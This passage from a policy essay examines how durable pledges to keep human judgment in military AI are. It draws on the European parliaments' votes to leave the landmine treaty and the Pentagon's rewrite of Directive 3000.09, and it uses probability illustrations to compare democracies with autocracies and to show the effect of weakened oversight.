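| Latvia | 66–14, on 16 April | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0, on 8 May | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1, on 4 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18, on 19 June | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 413–15, on 25 June | 20 February 2026 |

Across the countries' parliaments, 824 members voted to leave the mine ban treaty and 48 voted to stay. These are some of Europe's freest countries, and every step was lawful and public. Finland had taken the treaty seriously enough to destroy about a million mines to comply with it. Opposition parties, which are supposed to punish a government for breaking its word, mostly voted with the government.

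Legislators would face the same choice about a pledge to keep human judgment in the use of weapons if a hostile neighbour had faster weapons and war seemed possible. Requiring a vote protects the promise from a president who wants to drop it for no good reason, but gives little protection when most of the country is afraid.

The landmine votes are limited evidence, for two reasons. Russia had never accepted the ban, so the five countries were restraining themselves without any matching restraint from Russia. A parliament might be slower to abandon a pledge that its rival was visibly keeping. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty, so the threat did not lead every neighbor to withdraw.

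The landmine treaty also bars a country that is fighting a war when its six months' notice runs out from leaving until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and other members objected. The clause made it clear that Ukraine was departing from the agreed terms but did not prevent it from doing so.

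### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still discussed revision as a popular proposal and used the 2023 version as its main example.

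The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit the administration's AI policy, which calls for systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central phrase of the existing directive. Hegseth could follow Trump's instructions whether or not he keeps that phrase.

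The administration's memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier governments and calls for faster adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a decisive shift away from putting cautious governance first. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce.

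Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, fears that haste will get Americans killed. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether adversaries might trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allies would close their bases to American forces. These are good questions about safety, but even a missile that works perfectly may attack without an officer's approval, and China would care more about whether that approval is required.

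Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that the existing text could adapt to new technology. He wanted Congress to codify the human role in decisions about force, which would protect that role from this revision and later ones.

Others want to change what the directive covers. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and CSIS argues that officials still apply this definition mainly to drones and munitions. CSIS wants it to include the software that assigns targets and directs the weapons. The directive's reviews would then cover the part of the system where human judgment is most likely to disappear. But CSIS also wants the military to start experimenting with greater autonomy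 now, so it sees the wider definition partly as a way to field such software. Tan wanted the definitions updated without an overhaul.

Wood and Hamilton focus on speed. Armies have good reason to retrain AI models on fresh battlefield data, but testing a model can take longer than developing the next one. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. They warn against simply cutting the reviews. An administration tempted to cut them could start with the requirement to retest a system after machine learning has changed how it operates. Deleting that requirement would be a small edit, but it would let an approved weapon change substantially without new approval.

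Congress could do little to stop any of this under current law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three laws, which require the Pentagon to submit annual reports, give notice of changes and disclose waivers. None requires Congress to agree. Hegseth could abolish the senior-level review, narrow the definitions or delete the phrase about human judgment, and tell the defence committees afterwards.

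The Pentagon appears ready to act without Congress on related matters. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs congressional authorisation, but an internal memo that Vincent obtained says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation.

Outsiders would also struggle to judge how much a new directive had changed in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the current one. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. If that is still true, abolishing the review would change very little, even if it looked dramatic.

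The Pentagon's public description of the directive is stricter than the directive's text. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" for weapons that engage only targets a person has selected, and the directive does not impose that limit. If Hegseth wrote the official's description into the new directive, he would tighten the rule considerably.

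### What notice is worth

Openly withdrawing from a commitment does less damage to a rival that has time to prepare. Suppose the US Navy can switch off human approval in a day, and China would need 18 months to build and test an equivalent system. If the United States drops a directive without warning, China is at a disadvantage for 18 months. Six months' notice under a treaty reduces that to a year, and it would take 18 months' notice to remove the disadvantage.

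Under older arms treaties, six months' notice of withdrawal was more useful when the departing country still had to build what the treaty banned. The United States had no working national missile defence when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its first interceptors were not in place until 2004, so Russia had more time than the treaty promised. After the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a missile within 16 days. That case is a better guide to military AI, because a government can develop banned software during the notice period and use it as soon as the period ends.

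China could protect itself by building its own autonomous systems and keeping them switched off, so that it would need only days of notice. But if both countries did this, each would own the weapons it had promised not to use, and either could secretly break the pledge by changing a setting.

Giving notice could even be dangerous in a crisis. If Washington announced during a confrontation over Taiwan that in a week its ships would stop waiting for human approval, Beijing would have a strong reason to delegate, or attack, before the week was over. A longer notice period avoids this by making withdrawal useless as a response to a crisis. A wartime lock on withdrawal would do the same while it held, but a president who expected to lose a fleet by obeying it would probably act as Ukraine did.

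### Whether one long-serving leader is steadier

American landmine policy changed six times between 1998 and 2025. An autocrat, by contrast, can keep a policy for decades without the risk that an election will replace him with someone who opposes it. China promised on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it has repeated the promise under every leader since. However, China has never faced a war in which first use was tempting, so nobody knows how firm its promise is.

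An autocrat can also drop a promise quickly. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Parliament approved the suspension the next day, and he signed the law within a week. The treaty had rules for withdrawal but none for suspension. Russia's parliament voted, as the Baltic parliaments had, but nobody expected it to refuse.

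Whether an autocracy's promise lasts longer therefore depends on how often its leader changes his mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a democracy has a 20% chance of changing leaders each year and an autocracy 5%, as in the earlier model, and that any new leader has a 30% chance of dropping the pledge at once. A sitting democratic leader has a 2% chance of dropping it each year, because she would have to explain herself, and a sitting autocrat has a 5% chance. The pledge then has a 7.6% chance of being reversed each year in the democracy and about 6.3% in the autocracy. Its chance of surviving ten years is 45% in the democracy and 52% in the autocracy.

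If the democracy puts the pledge into a law that blocks half of the attempts to drop it, the pledge's chance of survival rises to 68%. An autocrat cannot get the same benefit from a law he can change at will. Democracies' advantage in keeping open promises thus comes from putting them into law, which they have barely done with pledges to keep human judgment in military AI decisions.

### When the institutions themselves weaken

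All of this assumes that a democracy's institutions stay as strong as they were when it made the promise. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that asks thousands of experts to score countries, reported in March 2026 that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. It attributed much of the decline to weaker checks on the president. V-Dem still counted the country as an electoral democracy, one that holds free and fair elections. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, still placed the United States in the low 80s and China at 9.

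Scores based on expert opinion may exaggerate a decline in democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide decline that experts reported. Experts may have become more pessimistic after reading about threats to democracy. But this criticism predates the events of 2025, and it is weaker where a government has openly dismissed the people who were supposed to check it.

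A national score is also too broad for a rival's purposes, because elections could stay fair while the Pentagon lost everyone able to investigate a missile system. The checks on military AI have weakened in ways beyond the dismissal of inspectors general and the cuts to the weapons testing office. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose offices help decide whether a new weapon is legal. He said that he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

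When a government cuts an oversight body, a rival should conclude that a breach has become somewhat more likely. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States is keeping its pledge. It also estimates that a government breaking the pledge would have a 50% chance of cutting its inspectors, while one keeping it would have a 25% chance of doing so, to save money or speed up procurement. After seeing the cuts, China should lower its estimate that the United States is keeping its pledge to 43%.

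The second is that silence is weaker evidence from then on. Under the earlier formula, five years without a scandal would raise China's estimate from 43% to about 55% if the exposure rate stayed at 10% a year. If the cuts halved that rate, the same five years would raise the estimate only to 49%, still well below its original level.

China could at least see these cuts, because American newspapers reported them and members of Congress complained. The United States is much less likely to notice if Xi replaces an honest inspector with an obedient one. But a new administration may need years to reverse cuts that can be ordered in a day, because it would have to hire and train investigators before a lack of reported violations was again evidence of compliance.
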